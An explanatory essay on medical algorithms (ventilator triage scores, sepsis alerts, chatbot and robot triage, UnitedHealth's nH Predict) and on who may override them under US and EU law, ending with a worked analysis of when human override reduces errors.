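In early 2020, hospitals expected to have more COVID-19 patients than ventilators, and many US states and hospitals wrote rules for deciding which patients would get one. Most of these rules relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 according to how badly each is failing. A high total suggests that a patient is likely to die.

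A widely copied policy from the University of Pittsburgh converted the SOFA total into one to four points and added two or four more for other illnesses likely to shorten life. Patients with the lowest combined score went first. A patient with mild organ failure but a terminal cancer might score 1 + 4 = 5, and a patient with severe organ failure who was otherwise healthy might score 3 + 0 = 3, so the second patient would get the ventilator. A triage officer who was treating neither patient would apply the rule, so that no doctor had to choose between their own patients.

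These policies used SOFA to predict which patients with COVID-19 would survive on a ventilator, but it did so poorly. In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 patients who needed a ventilator for COVID-19 pneumonia. They calculated how often a patient who died had a worse score than a patient who survived. A coin toss would achieve 50%, and SOFA achieved 59%. Age alone did better, at 66%, although many policies had kept age out of the main score to avoid discriminating against older people.

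In 2021, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that the score also overestimated the risk of death for Black patients in US hospitals, so using it to ration ventilators would have given some of them too low a priority. One likely reason is that SOFA counts creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys work poorly. Long-term kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, can therefore raise a patient's score because of a condition that existed before the emergency. There is little evidence that US hospitals refused ventilators on the basis of these scores, so the harm remained mostly hypothetical.

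### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs are easy to miss on a busy ward. Warning systems scan electronic health records for these signs and alert a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine and treat the patient.

An early and widely used sepsis-prediction system from the records company Epic performed badly when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently in 2021. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives its sensitivity as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%. It flagged 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and only 12 of every 100 patients it flagged had sepsis. To find those 33 patients, staff would have to check about 275, of whom 242 would not have sepsis. Epic has since changed the model,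 so these figures may not reflect its current performance.

Studies of later systems have reported fewer deaths, but most cannot prove that the alerts were responsible. About 2,000 staff at five Johns Hopkins hospitals used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 18.7% lower in relative terms than when they did not. Both groups had alerts, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses.

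Another system sent alerts to emergency department nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the system was introduced. The researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and for existing trends, but a before-and-after study can't rule out that other changes in the hospital contributed.

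The largest randomised evidence comes from the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, in which 45 wards with about 60,000 adult patients switched on a sepsis alert at different, randomly chosen times between 2019 and 2021. According to NEJM Clinician, the alert went to both the nurse and the doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it and record what they did. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, with an adjusted reduction of about 15%.

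A doctor writing in Sensible Medicine admitted being too impressed by that relative figure at first, and criticised the trial's report for never discussing whether the absolute benefit was large enough to matter. If 3 in every 100 patients on a ward would otherwise die, a 15% reduction saves about one life per 220 patients. That is worthwhile if the alert costs little and does not distract staff from other patients. The trial also ran through the pandemic, which makes it harder to compare wards before and after they switched the alert on, even with statistical adjustment.

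The SCREEN alert used a simple rule, not machine learning. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion). The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives therefore comes from a checklist that a nurse could complete by hand, combined with a requirement to respond. Taken together, smaller randomised trials of various alerts are compatible with anything from a substantial fall in deaths to a slight rise.

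### Emergency departments and chatbots

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a triage nurse sorts them by urgency, usually into five levels. Some hospitals use software that suggests a level based on the patient's symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and medical history. The nurse can accept the suggestion or choose another level. A patient rated less urgent than they are may deteriorate in the waiting room, while patients delay one another if too many are rated highly urgent.

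Randomised trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments have mostly measured how quickly patients are treated. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 trial with 598 patients in which staff saw Epic's alerts for about half the patients, while alerts for the rest were silenced. In a Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients had antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Faster treatment should help, but neither result shows how many more patients survived.

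Chatbots now give similar advice before a patient reaches a nurse. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test of it the following month. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. Three physicians had independently judged how urgent each case was.

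ChatGPT Health did well with cases of medium urgency and worse with the most and least urgent ones. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with lungs about to fail, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Medical Economics notes that in some of these answers the chatbot named the warning signs but still recommended waiting.

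These figures come from written cases, and chatbots have changed since early 2026, so a current chatbot could miss a larger or smaller share of real users' emergencies. The missed emergencies are still worrying because someone at home who reads that they can wait until tomorrow may have no other opinion to compare it with, whereas a nurse who gets a bad suggestion can look at the patient.

People can also get less help from a chatbot than it is capable of giving. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35%, and chose the right level of care no more often than people who used whatever source they normally would. Users left out important details or did not follow good suggestions.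 Those chatbots are now old, but testing a chatbot on complete written cases still doesn't measure how well people use it.

### Robots that assess casualties

After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, emergency crews had about 250 casualties within minutes. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, tests whether machines could help assess casualties in such disasters. Drones or ground robots search the site and report what is wrong with each person they find, without touching anyone or receiving human help.

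*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came fourth of eleven in the first round of field tests. Volunteers and medical mannequins played the casualties, and a robot could score up to 12 points for each one. It got four points for correctly reporting whether the casualty had severe bleeding and four for correctly reporting whether they had difficulty breathing, but only two points for each if it reported them in the second half of the run. The remaining points were for reporting injuries to the head, body and limbs, and whether the casualty's eyes, speech and movements were normal.

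The team's cameras and other sensors often failed to produce an answer. To fill the gaps, the researchers asked three emergency specialists how injuries and symptoms are related and turned their replies into probabilities. For example, because losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, the software can conclude that severe bleeding is likely when a camera detects a missing leg, even if no sensor has picked up blood.

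This raised the share of the 180 possible assessments that the system got right from 14% to 53% across 20 casualties. Most of the gain came from giving more answers, 171 instead of 55. The share of its answers that were correct rose only from 46% to 56%. It was right about breathing difficulty in 16 of 19 cases, but about severe bleeding in only 12 of 19, and random guessing would get about half of the bleeding cases right. The results exclude the team's third scenario, an airplane crash, because of a hardware failure.

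A rescue team could use such reports to decide where to look first. At this level of accuracy, though, it would be dangerous to pass over a casualty because a robot had reported no severe bleeding.

### How an insurer's prediction becomes a denial

Insurers use algorithms to predict how long a patient will need care. The best-known example is nH Predict, from a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth. Its use became controversial in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers manage publicly funded cover for older Americans. Many patients in these plans go from hospital to a nursing home to recover from, for example, a fall or a stroke.

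The tool compares a new patient with records of earlier ones who had similar diagnoses, ages, living arrangements and physical abilities. It then estimates how many days of care the patient will need and gives a likely discharge date. This is only a forecast and does not refuse anything. It becomes a denial in several steps:

1. The insurer's care coordinator receives the estimate and plans around the discharge date.
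2. As the date approaches, the coordinator asks the nursing home for evidence that the patient still needs to be there.
3. A medical reviewer working for the insurer decides whether the evidence is good enough.
4. If it isn't, the patient receives a notice that payment will stop, sometimes only two days in advance.

If nobody appeals, the patient has to leave or pay for the rest of the stay. For someone who cannot yet walk safely or swallow properly, going home too early can be fatal.

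A forecast that is accurate on average can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose that half of all patients with one kind of hip fracture recover within 17 days and the other half take longer. A tool that predicts 17 days for each of them is working well, but an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts off half of them before they have recovered. This affects more patients when staff have to follow the prediction more closely. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay.

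UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's rules and the patient's condition. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in 2023, alleging that it used the predictions to override doctors who thought the patients needed more care. The two sides disagree about how free the insurer's staff were to depart from the software's estimate.

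## Who may overrule a medical algorithm: the clinician, the patient, the family or the insurer?

A doctor can usually reject an algorithm's recommendation, and a patient can refuse the treatment it recommends. Neither can normally insist on a scarce treatment when the allocation formula ranks other patients higher. Relatives or other surrogates decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, within limits that differ between countries. Insurers decide only whether to pay, but few patients can afford weeks of nursing care on their own.

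The power to overrule a medical algorithm is useful only if the person who holds it learns of the decision and can act before it takes effect. Many of the laws that grant this power guarantee only notice or only the chance to act in time.

### The clinician

Doctors owe their patients reasonable care, and following software does not release them from that duty. US medical device law relies on that duty in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision-support software from approval as a device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

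A doctor who reads a recommendation on a screen can reject it before anything happens to the patient. It is harder to overrule an algorithm that gives no alert, because the doctor has no recommendation to reject. Epic's early sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and doctors could help those patients only by recognizing the sepsis themselves.

Hospital policy can also take the decision away from the person at the bedside. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. But the hospital's rules required a doctor's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, and she said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood.

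Such rules have a purpose, since an alert can't help patients if staff ignore it, and staff had to respond to the successful alert in the SCREEN trial. But a hospital can require a nurse to examine the patient and write down why she disagrees without requiring the blood test.

Rules for scarce treatment leave clinicians less discretion. A surgeon in the UK's liver scheme can decline a liver offered for a particular patient, but cannot give it to another patient on the same ward. Under the University of Pittsburgh's 2020 ventilator policy, a doctor could contest a patient's initial place in the queue only by showing that the triage team had misapplied the rules. The policy allowed appeals on broader grounds against taking a ventilator away from someone already using it, but not objections to the scoring system.

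The argument for this strictness is that when good doctors fight for their own patients, the patients of less persistent doctors lose out. There is some evidence of this from liver transplants. Until 2002 the US ranking favoured patients in intensive care, and three Chicago hospitals later paid to settle federal allegations that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses or put them in intensive care to move them up the list. In 2002 the US switched to a score based mainly on blood tests, which are harder, but not impossible, to exaggerate. In 2012 investigators in Germany, which used the same kind of score, found that doctors at several transplant centres had falsified records, for instance by reporting dialysis that never took place.

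People can also bypass a ranking. The New York Times reported in 2025 that US organ procurement organisations had skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. The organisations replied that working down the list takes time and that they skipped patients to keep organs from going to waste. That may be true of some organs, but skipped patients usually don't find out, so they cannot object.

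The power to overrule an algorithm is safer with someone who has no patient in the queue. Since 2019, US doctors who think the liver formula gives a patient too little priority have applied to a national board of transplant specialists for more. They can apply while the patient is waiting, so a successful request takes effect before the next liver arrives. A ventilator shortage leaves no time for a national board, so many hospitals planned to use triage officers instead.

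### The patient

Patients who can make their own decisions may refuse any treatment, even if they will die without it. In 2002 an English court ruled that a hospital was acting unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, on a ventilator against her wishes. The right to refuse a treatment does not depend on who or what proposed it, so a recommendation from software does not weaken it.

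A patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. In Leslie Burke's case, the English Court of Appeal held in 2005 that a patient cannot require doctors to provide treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. Others can respect a refusal by leaving the patient alone, but meeting a demand requires their work and, when treatment is scarce, takes a liver or a ventilator from someone else. A patient whom the UK's liver formula ranks tenth may have a good argument against its five-year limit and still not be entitled to the next liver.

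Patients can still challenge a ranking on legal grounds. In 2020 disability groups complained that an Alabama emergency plan let hospitals deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. The state agreed to withdraw those criteria after the federal health department's civil rights office intervened. The groups could act in time because the plan was public.

Individual patients often have no comparable written information. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, similar tools for tuberculosis and eye disease in Zambia, and chatbots that triage patients by mobile phone in Ghana. They report that nobody tells Tanzanian patients that software has read their X-rays or how often the software is wrong, and that patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result.

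Such a programme will inevitably make mistakes. In an early Tanzanian test, the software scored a patient with tuberculosis higher than a patient without it about 84% of the time. A patient it wrongly clears goes home untreated and may infect others. Brown and Yamoah rely on published studies and deployment guides, and acknowledge that no systematic research shows what patients in the region understand about these systems.

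They propose that patients should know about the software before they consent to it and should always be able to get a human review. Human review is much harder to provide, because programmes use the software where they have no radiologist. A programme could at least send a radiologist elsewhere any borderline X-rays and those of patients who still have symptoms after a negative result.

Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients about the use of AI in their treatment by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The requirement does not give patients a right to have a person decide instead.

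### Switching off a defibrillator

A patient with an implanted defibrillator cannot veto a shock as it happens, but can have the shocks switched off in advance.

In 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional association of heart specialists, published a consensus statement on requests to switch off implanted heart devices. The society concluded that patients with decision-making capacity may make these requests whether or not they are terminally ill. It also concluded that granting them is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia, because the patient is refusing a treatment and, if a lethal rhythm follows, the heart disease is the cause of death. A clinician with a moral objection does not have to switch off the device, but must help find a colleague who will.

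Turning off an implanted defibrillator's shocks doesn't require surgery. A specialist changes the settings with an external programmer and can leave the pacemaker function on. In an emergency, a nurse can tape a magnet over the device, which in most models suspends the shocks until someone removes the magnet.

The usual obstacle to switching off an implanted defibrillator is that nobody discusses it in time. In 2004 Nathan Goldstein and colleagues published interviews with the relatives of 100 patients who had died with one. The relatives recalled a discussion about switching it off in only 27 cases, mostly in the last days of life, and said that eight patients had received shocks in the minutes before they died.

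In a 2014 study, a Swedish team led by Annika Kinch Westerdahl read the data stored in implanted defibrillators after patients had died, rather than relying on memory. The team found that 31% of the patients had received a shock in their last 24 hours. About half had a do-not-resuscitate order, but in roughly two-thirds of those cases the defibrillator was still set to deliver shocks the day before death.

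Practice may have improved since then. A hospital could prevent most of these shocks by having doctors ask about the defibrillator whenever they write a do-not-resuscitate order.

### The family or another surrogate

Most US states set a legal order of surrogates for patients who have not appointed one, typically starting with the spouse and then the adult children. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows, what is in the patient's best interests. In England, relatives have no such power unless the patient gave it to them in a lasting power of attorney. Doctors must consult them but make the decision themselves. A daughter can therefore refuse a ventilator for her unconscious father in much of the US, while in England she can usually only tell the doctors what he would have wanted.

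Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those the patient had chosen were no more accurate, nor were those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

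In a later review, Wendler and Annette Rid found that making the decision also harmed at least a third of surrogates emotionally, often for months and sometimes for years. They later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys of people of similar age, sex and background to estimate what a patient wanted. Critics objected that it would treat the patient as a typical member of a group and ignore the patient's own values.

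Brian Earp and colleagues responded to this objection in 2024 by proposing a personalised version of the predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a large language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. When the patient could no longer speak, the surrogate or doctor would describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues argue that this is technically feasible and that the predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons better than a survey does. Their article includes no test on patients.

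A high score for predicting patients' treatment choices could be misleading. Suppose 80% of people would refuse a ventilator in some condition. A program that always answers "refuse" would be right 80% of the time, more often than the average surrogate, but wrong about every patient who wanted the ventilator. Wrongly withholding a ventilator is also a more serious mistake than wrongly starting one, because doctors can stop an unwanted ventilator later but cannot revive a patient who has died.

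Personal data should help to identify patients with unusual wishes, but only if it contains the relevant information, and few people mention ventilators in their emails. When there is little relevant material, the model has to rely on what people in general say, which is the fault Earp and colleagues set out to correct. Its answer may also come in the patient's own style and so seem more trustworthy than it is. Researchers can check the predictions only against what people say while they are well, but some people who become seriously disabled value their lives more than they expected to.

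Other objections would remain even if the predictions were accurate. Some patients care more about having their family decide than about whether the family guesses their wishes correctly. A hospital or insurer that saves money when treatment stops should not control the model. An unconscious patient cannot consent to a company reading their messages, so anyone who wants a predictor has to arrange it in advance.

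A surrogate at the bedside is well placed to overrule a prediction of what the patient would want, provided the doctors tell the surrogate about it. If only the doctors see the prediction, it could shape their advice without the family having any chance to say that it sounds nothing like the patient.

### The insurer and nH Predict

An insurer cannot forbid treatment, but its contract lets it refuse to pay for care that is not medically necessary. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, shows how such a refusal can affect a patient. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he needed more and paid for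 nearly a year of care themselves, until he died.

Patients like Lokken can appeal to an independent reviewer for a fast decision. Medicare Advantage plans must give at least two days' notice before they stop paying for a nursing home, and the appeal is normally due by noon on the day before payment ends. Someone recovering from a stroke may have about a day to understand the notice, find help and object. The plan also does not have to say in the notice that software predicted the discharge date.

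According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% covers only appealed denials, and the patients who appealed probably had better cases than average, so headlines are wrong to call it a "90% error rate". At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. Even if only one in ten of those was wrong, about 10,000 patients would wrongly stay without cover, compared with the 180 who got it back.

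The pattern extends beyond one tool. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

The suit has narrowed since the families filed it in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims. The breach-of-contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The central question is therefore who made the decisions, and the families could win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling that a "faulty premise."

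In the same order, from March 2026, the magistrate judge told the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care. These records may matter most, because a reviewer who risks punishment for departing from an estimate has little freedom to do so. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code or the data behind it.

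The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that developed the tool, in 2019. This finding fits the families' account but does not show how much of the increase came from the software, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and methods at the same time.

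The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the families' experts more time and required both sides to propose other extensions. A judgment could compensate families and change how insurers treat later patients, but it will come years too late to change anyone's care in 2022.

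### State laws that require a human reviewer

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to assess requests, but only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not base its decision solely on group data, such as a comparison with earlier patients.

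Several other states have passed similar laws. Maryland's resembles California's. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and exercise independent judgment. Nebraska prohibits insurers from refusing care solely on the basis of AI and requires them to disclose that they use it.

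None of these laws would have helped Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. States also have little power to regulate employers who insure their own workers. Federal rules in force since 2024 do require Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and under Medicare's guidance a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment.

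A reviewer's signature offers little protection if the reviewer spends almost no time on the case. Potter describes a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleging that its PxDx system let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. SB 1120 sets maximum times for decisions, generally five business days or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for a doctor to look at the file. It also leaves patients poorly informed, because insurers have to describe their use of AI only in their written policies, which regulators can inspect, and not in refusal letters.

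### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Original Medicare, the public alternative to private Medicare plans, has rarely required advance approval. That changed in January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to help review requests. The procedures include steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Medicare left out emergency care, so few of these decisions directly concern survival. But the companies earn money from refusals, which makes WISeR the clearest public test of how that incentive affects override rights.

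The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, justifies the scheme with an estimate that wasteful care makes up about 25% of US health spending. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, sets out the procedure. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If an advance request is refused, the doctor can resubmit it as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor goes ahead anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the denial can be appealed.

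These rights are strong on paper. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. The companies receive a share of the savings when they refuse a request or claim that does not meet Medicare's criteria. They lose that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and CMS can cut their pay for inaccurate or late decisions.

The loss of payment deters wrongful refusals only if somebody contests them. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests. If doctors and patients contested them as rarely as in Medicare Advantage in 2023, they would challenge 12 and win about 10, and the company would keep its payment for the other 90 unless an audit caught them. Resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so the company should keep its payment for fewer than 90, but doctors still need the time to resubmit.

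They also have to know about the refusal. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters of complaint that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months.

| Company | State | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
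| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said did not affect its clinical reviews. But the letters are meant to let doctors resubmit refused requests, and a doctor who never receives one cannot do so, however sound the review was.

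The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing the government. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the later letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The evidence for delays is stronger. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals' association ran the survey, and hospitals have an interest in the result.

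WISeR was still running in early December 2026. GAO concluded in May that the government should have submitted the scheme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a stopgap spending law without the ban. That law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to block its funding. Unless it is stopped, the scheme runs until the end of 2031.

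### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit legal statement of a power to override. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and guard against relying on it too much. Those people must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Kandikatla and Radeljić interpret this authority as including the independence to question the system's output, which a nurse who fears discipline does not have.

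The act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages emergency patients. It also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential services such as healthcare. In private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing. A private insurer's tool for predicting when care should end does not clearly fall under any of these.

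These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage and dispatch. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives hospital staff, not patients, the power to override the system. This works well in triage, where a nurse who sees a suggested level of urgency can change it before the patient goes to the waiting room. An ambulance dispatcher has less time to do this, and a caller whom the software has put low in the queue cannot override it. The act requires organisations to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and lets those people ask for an explanation of some harmful decisions. An explanation usually comes after the decision, so it is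 more useful for making a complaint than for getting an ambulance.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, has protected patients since 2018 from decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the patient can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

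According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated when a person approves every output, if that person lacks the authority or competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

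The same reasoning could apply to a medical score that staff almost always follow, and it fits transplant lists particularly well. A surgeon decides whether to accept a liver for the patient at the top, but nobody reviews the position of the patients below, who are usually not told when a liver goes to someone else. National law may authorise such a ranking, but it must then also protect the patients' interests. A human review that begins only after the transplant could correct an error in a patient's data, but it could help that patient only if another suitable liver became available.

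## Does letting people override the machine save lives?

Letting people override a machine saves lives only if they prevent more fatal mistakes than they cause. Most studies count mistakes rather than deaths, so the evidence is largely indirect. It suggests that people who are less accurate than the machine usually make results worse when they have the final say over every decision. They can still help by concentrating on cases the machine handles poorly.

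### When overriding reduces errors

Three quantities determine the result:

- **e** is the machine's error rate.
- **c** is the share of its errors that people catch and put right.
- **f** is the share of its correct decisions that people wrongly reverse.

For each decision the machine makes, people remove c × e errors on average and add f × (1 − e). Overriding therefore reduces errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

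Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong (e = 2%). People correct 12 of those errors (c = 60%), which leaves 8, but they also reverse 3% of the 980 correct decisions (f = 3%), which adds about 29. The total rises from 20 errors to about 37, even though people correct most of the machine's errors.

With the same e and c, overriding would help only if f stayed below about 1.2%. If the machine's error rate, e, fell to 0.2%, f would have to stay below about 0.12%, or one wrongful reversal in roughly 830 correct decisions.

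Even that assumes people will keep catching 60% of errors as errors become rarer, which is optimistic. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

People who require stronger evidence before overriding the machine lower f, because they make fewer wrongful reversals, but they also lower c, because they miss more of the machine's errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a checker who sees noisy evidence of an error and rejects a decision when the evidence passes a threshold. A checker who rejected every decision would catch every error, so a high c alone is little evidence that a checker can tell wrong decisions from right ones.

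Applied to the example, this model shows that people with such weak evidence do more good than harm only if they override rarely. If they raise their threshold until f falls from 3% to 1.2%, c falls from 60% to about 45%, and they still add more errors than they remove. They break even when f is about 0.8%, but then they catch only 39% of the errors. When f is 0.1%, they remove about three errors for every one they add.

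### Unequal harms and the cost of delay

Some mistakes are worse than others. If a machine error that people miss does M units of harm, and a wrongful reversal does R units, overriding reduces harm only if

c × e × M > f × (1 − e) × R

In the original example, people remove 12 errors and add 29, so overriding is worthwhile if M is more than about 2.5 times R. This could easily be true when a sepsis warning system fails to flag a patient, because an unnecessary examination does much less harm than untreated sepsis. R can also be larger than M, as it was when a remote assistant wrongly told a waiting Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

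*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a worked example in which language models, instead of people, checked pieces of work, half of them correct and half flawed. The models became more suspicious when they also saw a detailed record of how the work had been done. The share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct work they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

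Review also delays the decision for every patient whose case waits for a person, even if the person changes nothing. Suppose reviewers have good enough information to catch 60% of the errors with an f of 1%. They remove 12 errors per 1,000 decisions and add about 10, so if each error would kill a patient, review saves about two lives. But if waiting raises every patient's risk of death by more than about 0.2 percentage points, more patients die with review than without it.

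### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Selective deferral reduces both problems. The machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. Suppose the machine in the first example defers 100 of its 1,000 decisions, including 14 of the 20 it would get wrong. The person still has c = 60% and f = 3%.

| | Person reviews all 1,000 | Person reviews the 100 uncertain cases |
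|---|---|---|
| Machine errors among the reviewed cases | 20 | 14 |
| Errors removed | 12 | 8.4 |
| Errors added | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| Total errors afterwards | 37.4 | 14.2 |

Overriding now cuts total errors from 20 to about 14, and the other 900 decisions are not delayed. Among the uncertain cases, f could rise to almost 10% before people did more harm than good. People may need that margin, since cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for them too.

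Selective deferral works only as well as the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The most likely explanation is that the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

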